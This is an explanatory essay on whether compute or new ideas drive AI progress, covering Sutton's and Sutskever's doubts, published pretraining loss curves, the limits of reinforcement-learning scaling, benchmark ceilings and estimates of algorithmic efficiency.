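Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, is less sure than most of its readers that language models prove compute beats built-in human knowledge. In Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, he pointed out that training on the internet also puts human knowledge into a machine. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, just as methods that relied on compute overtook earlier ones built on human knowledge.

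In Sutton's view, present methods lack a continual loop in which an agent acts, observes what happens, receives some reward and adjusts itself. A text predictor learns only what a person would probably say next. It gets no feedback afterwards on whether saying so was right, and its parameters don't change if the world responds in an unexpected way. Sutton concludes that there is no right thing for it to say, because it has no goal.

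Patel objected that pretraining gives RL a starting point. A pretrained model gets some answers right, RL rewards it for those, and models built this way had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can work out the consequences of an assumption without observing anything, whereas an agent has to discover the consequences of its actions in the real world. He conceded that starting from human knowledge need not be a mistake, but said it had always turned out to be one, and speculated that researchers get too attached to it.

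In June 2026 he argued, according to The Decoder, that discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention, and that evaluation is what pure generative AI lacks most. It may produce a valuable new idea and then lose it, because nothing in the system identifies it as valuable.

AI systems have nevertheless made discoveries. Genewein and colleagues list examples that include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, and patches for security holes in Linux. In each case a program can test whether an idea works, which is the evaluation step Sutton asks for. His claim about *pure* generative AI therefore still holds, but it has little bearing on systems that developers train with RL and connect to proof checkers and test suites. The results of 2026 do not contradict the narrower prediction that remains, which is that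 progress will be much slower where the only way to evaluate an idea is to act in the world and wait.

### The models do not learn on the job

Developers normally freeze a model's parameters before they release it. The model can still use its context, the text it is currently working from, but it keeps nothing afterwards unless someone saves notes and feeds them back in. A new employee, by contrast, is useful after six months largely because of what they have learned about the clients and the company. Sutton explains the need for such learning with the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is too large for anyone to teach an agent in advance everything it will need to know in its particular situation.

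Simply continuing to train a model causes catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new overwrites something old. Sutton now considers this problem "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He also estimates there that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

People who disagree with Sutton about goals can still accept this objection. Patel argued for it for a year and a half. In an October 2025 interview, Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, gave it as one reason he thought AGI was still a decade away. Mowshowitz annotated the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*.

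This view predicts that models will do very well on self-contained tasks but disappoint as employees, which fairly describes models in 2026. Patel (2026) remarks in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. Still, the weakness has cost developers less revenue than one might have guessed. Anthropic's revenue has grown rapidly even though its models remember nothing from one customer to the next.

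### What the doubters have built

Several of the doubters now run companies. The sums in the table come from Patel's interview with Sutskever, The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, Kahn's *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (2026), and The Next Web's *NeoCognition raises $40M seed to build AI agents that specialise through experience*.

| Company | Founder | What it is looking for | Money |
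|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Ilya Sutskever | Better generalisation, by an undisclosed method | $3 billion |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | World models | About $1 billion |
| Adaption Labs | Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy | Models that adapt in use, with less compute | $50 million |
| NeoCognition | Yu Su | Agents that become specialists on the job | $40 million |

They have little compute by the standards of the large developers. SSI gets most of its chips from Google Cloud and has not disclosed how many, and AMI Labs had published no figure by late November 2026, according to the forecasting service FutureSearch. FutureSearch's median forecast is 0.11 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2028 for Ineffable Intelligence, whose founder, David Silver, led the work on the Go program AlphaGo. All the money SSI had raised when Sutskever spoke would cover about ten weeks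 of Anthropic's payments to SpaceX.

Sutskever answered that the comparison is misleading, because the big developers spend much of their compute on serving customers and divide the rest among many projects. New ideas have also needed surprisingly little compute. AlexNet, the image classifier that started the deep learning boom in 2012, used two GPUs, and no experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used more than 64. Patel wasn't fully persuaded. He replied that by public estimates OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, and that researchers adopted the transformer because it kept working as they made it bigger. Sutskever agreed with that last point. A small laboratory can find a good idea with little compute and still be unable to tell it from ideas that will fail at scale.

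Sutskever would almost certainly scale a new method once he had one. He says that more compute helps anyone who wants to build the best system, and he talks about future clusters the size of continents. He also expects companies to spend a great deal of compute on making a general learner expert in one field. LeCun's approach has already needed scale. Before he left Meta, researchers there trained a world model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video.

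Sutton is the partial exception. In 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab, whose goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns continuously on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes the design he presented that year, in which the system learns a separate learning rate for every connection in the network. Standard training adjusts all the parameters in response to each error, so it learns noise along with the pattern. According to The Next Web, Oak Lab's method found the pattern in tests where noise kept standard training from finding it. Nobody has come close to building the 20-watt agent. Sutton still wants methods that scale, but he disagrees with developers about what to scale. He told Patel that learning from experience would be "much more scalable" than learning from people.

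These researchers' doubts weaken the case for big data centres less than they may seem to, because if one of the researchers finds a better learning method for AI, the companies with the most chips will want to use it.

### Patel changes his mind, and Erdil does not

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, he said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

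Patel still thought the models lacked these abilities, and eleven days later he was still calling GPT-6 a narrow intelligence. But he now thought AI systems could supply the missing abilities themselves. AI had gone from barely coping with school mathematics competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years, and Patel argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics at which models are best. Developers mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, and they can measure that without a beautiful theory. He thinks a tireless system that connects ideas from neighbouring fields and tries thousands of them could make a lot of progress, perhaps as much in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and that learning on the job would be among the things it found.

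There is some evidence that this has begun. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its use of AI. The effect is large, but it applies to the kind of task that, it is widely agreed, models do well.

One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work in building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model cannot game. Patel replied that good general measures exist, such as loss on unseen text or the speed at which a system masters an unfamiliar video game. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees that progress will accelerate but rejects the conclusion that it will lead to general superintelligence. Lambert expects models to be superhuman at engineering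 large training systems within a few years, which will make experiments far easier to run without making the models very different in nature. Lambert also thinks that Sutskever was early rather than wrong, because good ideas matter more once engineering is easy.

Whether Patel is right depends on whether a search guided by measurable progress can find a new way of learning or can only improve the present one. AI's results in mathematics don't settle this, because people had already stated the problems it solved.

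Erdil, who helped correct the Chinchilla formula in 2024, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. His reason differs from Sutskever's. Such an explosion would require a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems with a fixed stock of chips and real-world data keep finding better ways to use them, and each improvement speeds up the next through many orders of magnitude. Erdil does not think the evidence supports much confidence that this will happen. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives it more than even odds and expects weaknesses such as the need for so much data to "melt away" once AI does the research.

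Erdil's long timeline therefore does not support the view that ideas matter more than compute. He doubts that better ideas can go that far without more chips and data, which is, if anything, a reason to keep buying chips.

One of his forecasts will help to test the others. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. Patel regards the speed at which people master a new game as one of the main differences between them and current AI. If a system could win after as little play as a person needs, that would suggest somebody had found what Sutskever is looking for. A system that needed 10,000 hours of practice would be more like Sutskever's first student.

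## Whether more compute still brings more capability

Erdil's video-game forecast runs until the end of 2027, but there is already good evidence on the narrower question of whether more compute still makes models more capable. Outsiders used to judge this from product launches, which reflect everything a developer has changed since the previous launch. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their successive models, so outsiders can now examine pretraining separately from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

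### The disappointing runs of 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, codenamed Orion, was a smaller step up from GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been from GPT-3. Sutskever told Reuters the same month that gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs lead to better AI, just as evidence was growing that this approach "may be hitting a wall".

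The reports conflated two kinds of failure. A run can miss its predicted loss, which would mean that the scaling law no longer holds or that the engineers made a mistake. Or the loss can fall as predicted, but customers may hardly notice any improvement.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Its loss fell to about 0.876, from 0.904 for GPT-4o, the company's main model of 2024, according to OpenAI's measurements as relayed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). But by then OpenAI had found a better use for its chips in post-training (everything that happens after pretraining, including RL). It probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025), because it concentrated on post-training and applied it to a smaller model.

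### What the loss curves show

OpenAI measured 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on the same sample of its own source code. Private code makes a good test because it cannot be in training data collected from the internet. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on an interview with OpenAI staff, records their joke that "a model is its monorepo loss". A monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code.

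The curve bends sharply in February 2026. Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The ratio could be anywhere from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

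Pretraining did stall at OpenAI for a long time, but it later started improving again, which counts against reading the 2024 reports as proof of a permanent limit. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka had been arguing for a year that pretraining was merely boring compared with RL. However, OpenAI plotted loss against the date, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. The missing plot matters a great deal here because a scaling law relates loss to compute, and a falling curve over time could come from more compute, better methods or both.

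A rough calculation suggests that compute was not enough by itself. According to *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI uses each whole version number to mark a hundredfold increase in scale, which would make GPT-4.5 about a tenfold step beyond GPT-4. Over that step, the loss fell by 0.034, from about 0.91 to 0.876. It would have to fall another 0.116 to reach 0.76, the loss of the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. At 0.034 for each tenfold increase, that would take 3.4 more steps, or more than 2,500 times the compute. But the training compute of the largest models grows about fivefold a year, or only about 17-fold over the 21 months between the release of GPT-4.5 and Pachocki's post. That would account for about a third of the further fall. OpenAI may have scaled up faster than the industry average, and the 0.034 figure is shaky, but neither would easily explain so large a gap.

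gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the LessWrong forum, offers an explanation that fits what outsiders know about OpenAI. The company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it fixed the problem with a model codenamed Spud, which also used two years of accumulated research. It then had far more compute available than its last successful run had used, and could scale up several times in quick succession. The pseudonymous author doesn't claim to have proved this, only that it is the explanation others have to beat.

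If gw is right, the steep part of the curve reflects a company catching up and shouldn't be expected to last long. According to overfeed.news's summary of the post, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the 2026 rate, but more than three years at the earlier rate.

### Why the two companies' curves are hard to compare

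Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December, which Kaplan presented as a response in kind to OpenAI's. Anthropic also measured loss on its own code. Techkoll reports that, by METR's reading, Anthropic's loss was still falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too, though the change is less clear. This supports gw's suspicion that the long flat stretch came from trouble at one company.

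The two companies' losses don't show which has the better model, because one company's code may be more repetitive and so easier to predict. Even on the same text, the average loss depends on how each model's software divides the text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file of 1,000 characters equally well, so that the negative logarithms of the probabilities add up to 270 for both. If the first model divides the file into 300 tokens, its average loss is 0.90. If the second uses longer tokens and needs only 250, its average loss is 1.08. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives 0.27 for both.

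This could also affect OpenAI's curve, because the company changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new one's vocabulary is about twice as large. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected curve would hide some of the progress made at that point. The philosopher Toby Ord worries more generally that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, because OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

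Ord has also objected that recent models train on more code than older ones did, so a test made of code may make them look better than they are. Tests of models whose weights anyone can download provide some evidence against this. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the losses of 19 such models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. Models that did well on one kind of text generally did well on the others. Ivanov could not test OpenAI's models, which may have trained more heavily on code.

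### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan's main complaint about loss is that it misses what RL adds. To show this, Kaplan compared the losses with a capability index, a single score that summarises a model's results on many tests. Epoch AI developed the method, which assigns each test a difficulty and each model an ability, choosing the values that best explain which models did well on which tests. A model gets credit for passing hard tests even if every model now passes the easy ones, so the index can keep rising after individual tests stop distinguishing between models. The units are arbitrary, and a score of 140 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 70.

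The index in the table is Anthropic's own version, which adds many private tests to the public ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with those Epoch AI publishes. The OpenAI and Anthropic losses each come from that company's own code.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
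| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of that gain came from RL. OpenAI also trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, so their scores reflect more inference compute as well, and the table does not separate this effect from that of RL.

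GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models in the table, yet o1 and o3 both beat it, which explains why a bigger pretraining run could look like a failure in early 2025. But GPT-4.5 also beats GPT-4o by ten points without the training in long reasoning that o1 and o3 had. Better pretraining was still producing better models, but reasoning training, a newer method, produced larger gains and for a while cost much less.

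### How far reinforcement learning can scale

RL took little compute because developers had done so little of it. Khatri and colleagues noted that RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took under 4% as much compute as pretraining. Suppose a developer starts at 4% and multiplies its RL compute by ten several times, while keeping pretraining compute the same.

| RL compute as a share of pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Total compared with the row above |
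|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.04 | |
| 40% | 1.40 | 1.35 times |
| 400% | 5.00 | 3.6 times |
| 4,000% | 41.00 | 8.2 times |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds about a third to the cost of training. The third tenfold increase costs nearly as much as scaling up all training compute tenfold. OpenAI's o3 scored 6.5 points higher on the index than o1, and that step was comparable to the first tenfold increase if reinforcement learning began at a similar share of training compute to DeepSeek's. GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, but it took a far bigger pretraining run.

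In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord made the best-known argument that this period of gains from relatively little compute could not last. Ord compared OpenAI's published charts of o1's accuracy against RL compute and against inference compute. A tenfold increase in RL compute raised accuracy about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, so an improvement that took 100 times as much inference compute would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. Ord then used earlier estimates that a thousandfold increase in inference compute is worth about a hundredfold increase in training. Because matching that thousandfold increase would take about a million times as much RL compute, so would matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining.

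The figure of a million rests on one company's charts for one model and one school mathematics exam, joined to estimates from other settings, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Ord's explanation of *why* RL should be inefficient is sturdier. In pretraining, the model gets something to learn from at every token. In RL with a simple pass mark, it may write tens of thousands of tokens and then receive a single verdict. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in that verdict, in bits, is

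H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When a model is trained on pass-or-fail results, each result provides an average of one bit of information if the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.08 bits if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. As developers move on to longer and harder tasks, each attempt takes more compute and may provide less information for training.

Some bits of information are worth more than others, though. Knowing whether a program runs is worth more to a paying customer than a great deal of information about punctuation in web text, and all RL training goes toward things the developer has chosen to reward. Developers can also provide better feedback by scoring each step of the work instead of giving a single verdict.

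The ceilings Khatri and colleagues found are consistent with Ord's pessimism about repeating one recipe. A developer has to keep changing something besides the amount of compute, for example by pretraining a better model for RL to start from.

Results across the industry have not flattened so far. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its public index has risen roughly linearly since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and reasoning models were again responsible. But a linear rise over time is compatible with sharply diminishing returns to compute, because developers were multiplying their compute throughout.

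The timing at individual companies also points to RL. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong thread begun in 2024, observes that each company's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If large-scale RL was the cause, Anthropic may have adopted it later. METR's report on Anthropic attributes the company's faster progress mainly to AI helping with the research. A one-time speedup from adopting RL should leave Anthropic progressing steadily at the new, faster rate, whereas AI that improves AI research should make progress keep accelerating.

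Ivanov's study of the 19 open models gives the best available estimate of how much of the improvement comes from outside pretraining. The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's index score from its pretraining loss and release date. If two models have the same loss, the formula predicts that the one released a year later will score 6.9 points higher (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group were gaining 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the improvement (margin of error 35% to 75%) would have happened without any fall in loss.

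That half includes better RL methods and better training problems as well as more RL compute, so it is an upper limit on RL compute's contribution to these models. Many of these developers also learn from stronger developers' published work and model outputs, which might make their post-training improve faster than it otherwise would. It is unknown whether the same share holds for OpenAI or Anthropic, as Ivanov largely acknowledges.

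### Longer reasoning and more attempts

Loss does not measure the gains from inference compute. A model that writes out its reasoning solves harder problems, but according to overfeed.news, OpenAI reports that this does not lower the model's perplexity.

How much extra inference compute helps depends on whether anyone can recognise a right answer. Suppose a model has one chance in a thousand of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a program can check the result. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

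1 − (1 − 0.001)^k

If a model solves a problem on average once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 10% with 100 attempts, 63% with 1,000, and almost 100% with 10,000. If a checker can identify the right answers, a developer can turn a model that nearly always fails into one that nearly always succeeds by paying for more attempts. Without a checker, 10,000 attempts produce about ten right answers among thousands of wrong ones, and choosing the most common answer may make things worse.

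This is why o1 did better when a learned scoring system picked among 1,000 attempts than when it took a vote among 64. It also suggests that extra inference compute should help most in mathematics and programming, and much less with business strategy. One weakness of the formula is that attempts by the same model tend to fail in the same way. If training has not given the model the idea a problem requires, its chance of success is zero however many times it tries.

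In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a matching acceleration. In a research note that Techkoll describes, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models improve in two ways, by predicting the next token better and by making better use of many tokens in a row. If they are right, OpenAI's gains from 2024 to 2025 came mostly from the second, so the index rose while the loss stood still, and in 2026 more of the gains came from the first.

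The researchers offer this as a hypothesis. If it is right, the loss curve is less exciting, because pretraining sped up sevenfold but OpenAI's models did not improve seven times faster overall. It would also give developers a reason for optimism, but one they may owe to luck, since one kind of scaling happened to recover as another was faltering, and they cannot count on that happening every time.

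### ARC-AGI-3 and the mathematics of 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

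The two November scores come from the same model, so training compute doesn't explain the difference. Changing the setup, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves, raised the score by 30 points. Setups probably also explain why *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of an earlier version, could report 99.9%. On the standard setup, the newer Astra scored lower than Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 79% according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

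The rise from under 1% to 70.3% is harder to dismiss, but more compute is unlikely to be the main cause. At the usual rate of growth, the training compute of the largest models only triples in eight months. A modest increase could produce a big jump in the score if it took models past some threshold of ability, and the newer models may also have thought for longer. Developers could also have trained on similar games once they had seen what the test was like, as Sutskever would expect. The result does rule out the view that models of this general kind cannot work out unfamiliar rules by trial and error. Erdil's forecast will test whether they can do it in large, messy games with no training on anything similar.

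Mathematics gives better evidence about general ability, because a model can't have trained on the solution to an unsolved problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and helped solve long-standing open problems. gw infers from the labels on OpenAI's loss chart that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model built on the same pretraining run, later solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations of fluid flow. In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that on 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match an ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, and that a proof in Lean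 confirms the main result.

These results came soon after OpenAI's loss fell below 0.8, which suggests that better pretraining contributed to them. Earlier models allow a crude check. GPT-4.5 had good pretraining for its time but no long reasoning, and o3 had long reasoning on an older base. Neither achieved anything comparable. The models of 2026 combine good pretraining with long reasoning and can also work on a problem for days. This comparison is only suggestive, because OpenAI changed many other things in the meantime. It also doesn't show what share of the improvement came from compute and what share from method.

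No one could have predicted these results from the loss curve either. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore a guess, though by someone who has seen more of the evidence than most, and the scaling law supports only the part about the loss.

### The supposed wall

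The opposing claim is that returns have already diminished to almost nothing. Shukla bases a version of this claim on MMLU-Pro scores. The curve of scores against compute reaches 90%, which Shukla takes as a stand-in for AGI, at about 10²⁵ FLOP, and then flattens towards 95%. Its slope falls from about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at 10²⁵ FLOP to about 3 points at 10²⁶ FLOP and less than one beyond 10²⁷.

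Shukla anchored the curve on only two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and used the wrong exponent for compute. Shukla took the exponent 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues, but their formula applies it to the number of parameters. The exponent for compute is about 0.15. Each tenfold increase in compute removes 54% of the loss above the floor with an exponent of 0.34, but only 29% with 0.15, so Shukla's curve shows models using up the possible improvement far too quickly.

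The argument would still fail with the slip corrected, because the flattening comes mostly from the exam's ceiling. On the older MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. GPT-4.1 was about three points below that limit, so any later model was bound to look disappointing. FrontierMath's hardest tier now has the same problem, and a successor to GPT-6 Astra could be vastly better at mathematics but gain at most two points.

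Percentage points are a poor measure of progress, even when scores are far from the ceiling. Going from 90% to 95% adds five points but halves the number of mistakes, and someone who has to check a model's work cares about the mistakes.

A better test of whether scaling has hit a wall would hold compute fixed and check whether the best achievable score changes. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 that they evaluated themselves. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models fall below after post-training. The resulting line shows roughly what the best developers could achieve with a given amount of compute. They then fitted the line to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, for releases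 up to March 2025.

On four of the six tests, which covered general knowledge, science questions and several kinds of reasoning, the line marking the best achievable score for a given amount of pretraining compute hardly moved over time. At most about 4% of the newer models beat it, compared with the 2% expected if nothing had changed. More compute still raised the best achievable score on these tests. The line for hard mathematics problems kept rising. In mathematics, pretrained models also scored well below what they could reach after post-training, whereas on MMLU-Pro they were already close to that level.

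| Test | What it asks for | Estimated best score at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% |
| MUSR | Reasoning over long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

Zhang and colleagues also used S-shaped curves, so their curves flatten near the top for the same reason as Shukla's. Their evidence is better because they test the curves on later models and let the ceiling differ between tasks. But the models they compare are open and mostly much smaller than frontier systems, and the period ends before most of the growth in RL. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of training could raise the curves that had not shifted.

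For the models the study covers, developers needed a larger pretraining budget to score higher on MMLU-Pro, but in mathematics they could also score higher on the same budget by waiting a few months for someone to improve the method.

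## How much progress comes from compute and how much from new ideas

A developer needs fewer chips if it can gain more by waiting for better methods. That gain depends on how fast methods are improving and whether they would keep improving if developers stopped adding compute.

### Estimating ideas as a remainder

Nobody can count ideas, so researchers estimate their effect as the progress that growth in compute does not explain. They define *effective compute* as A × T, where T is the compute used to train a model and A is algorithmic efficiency. They use a scaling law to work out how much compute last year's method would have needed to match this year's model. Dividing that by the compute the developer used gives the growth in A. Economists estimate technological progress in the same way, as the growth in output that extra workers and machines do not explain.

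Since A and T multiply, it is natural to divide the credit by logarithms. If efficiency grows by a factor *a* each year and compute by a factor *t*, efficiency's share of progress is ln a / (ln a + ln t). The table applies this formula to published estimates, with training compute growing fivefold a year. The 60-fold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The others come from a survey of the evidence by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

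| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Efficiency's share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, at the largest scale | 2.5 times | 36% |
| Pretraining | 3 times | 41% |
| All stages of training | 3.5 times | 44% |
| All stages of training, a 2026 estimate | 10 times | 59% |
| Catching up with a fixed level of capability | 60 times | 72% |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of AI, tracked the cheapest model to reach each level of capability, so its figure describes the progress of followers, who know that the goal is reachable and can copy much of the earlier work. Estimates also depend on the test used. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, found gains of 2.5 to 3.5 times a year on text prediction and general exams but more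 than tenfold in mathematics and coding. Lifland settled on 6.3 times, which attributes 55% of progress to software, but noted that another statistical method put software's share at only 5% to 40%. Amodei, who can see data that outsiders can't, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

The remainder also includes things that few people would call ideas. A developer that pays experts to write thousands of training problems gets a better model for the same training compute, and this method counts the improvement as algorithmic progress.

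Any error in the compute figure also carries over into the estimate of how much progress came from new ideas. When Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large training run might explain the model's sudden advance. A forum post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, guessed from Anthropic's chip supply that the run used about 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have been roughly on trend. In December McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models had used less than a tenth of that. If Mythos was one of those models, anyone who relied on the guess would have underestimated Anthropic's efficiency by a factor of at least ten.

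### GPT-5 and the cost of experiments

GPT-5 came out six months after GPT-4.5 and outperformed it with probably less training compute, so for this pair the remainder method attributes more than 100% of the improvement to ideas. This seems to weaken the case for the bet on scaling, because a few months' work on post-training improved OpenAI's models more than a large increase in pretraining did.

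But the training figure leaves out the inference compute that GPT-5 used for reasoning and the research behind the model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Studies of Chinese companies and of OLMo 3, a family of open models, found similar proportions.

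Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and spends 10 on the final run. If it halved the final run and spent 20 more units on experiments, its total use would rise to 115 units, but outsiders would see a better model whose final run took half the compute. GPT-5 shows that a developer can improve its models without continuing to enlarge its final run. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI could have found the better method with fewer chips.

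We can't tell from history how much those experiments mattered, because staff and compute grew at the same time. Staff at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate from changes in relative prices how well researchers can substitute for experiments, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues would like developers to give research teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare what they discover. That would be expensive, and a cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

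### Gains that appear only at scale

Some ideas may also be useful only with enough compute. An earlier study estimated that better methods made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which ideas were responsible. They removed innovations one at a time from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for better data, tokenizers and other changes brought the total to about 76 times.

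Training LSTMs and transformers at several sizes revealed most of the missing gain. To get within 3.4 of the lowest possible loss, the LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer. To get within 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolated to 1.3×10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, the transformer's advantage grows to 352-fold. Switching from Kaplan's recipe for dividing compute between model size and training data to Chinchilla's multiplies the gain by another 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6. Together these explain a gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the transformer and the Chinchilla recipe, the two changes that are worth more at larger scale.

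The mathematics is simple. If the loss above the floor falls as C^−p with the old method and as C^−q with the new one, and q is larger than p, the compute that the new method saves grows in proportion to

C^(1 − p/q)

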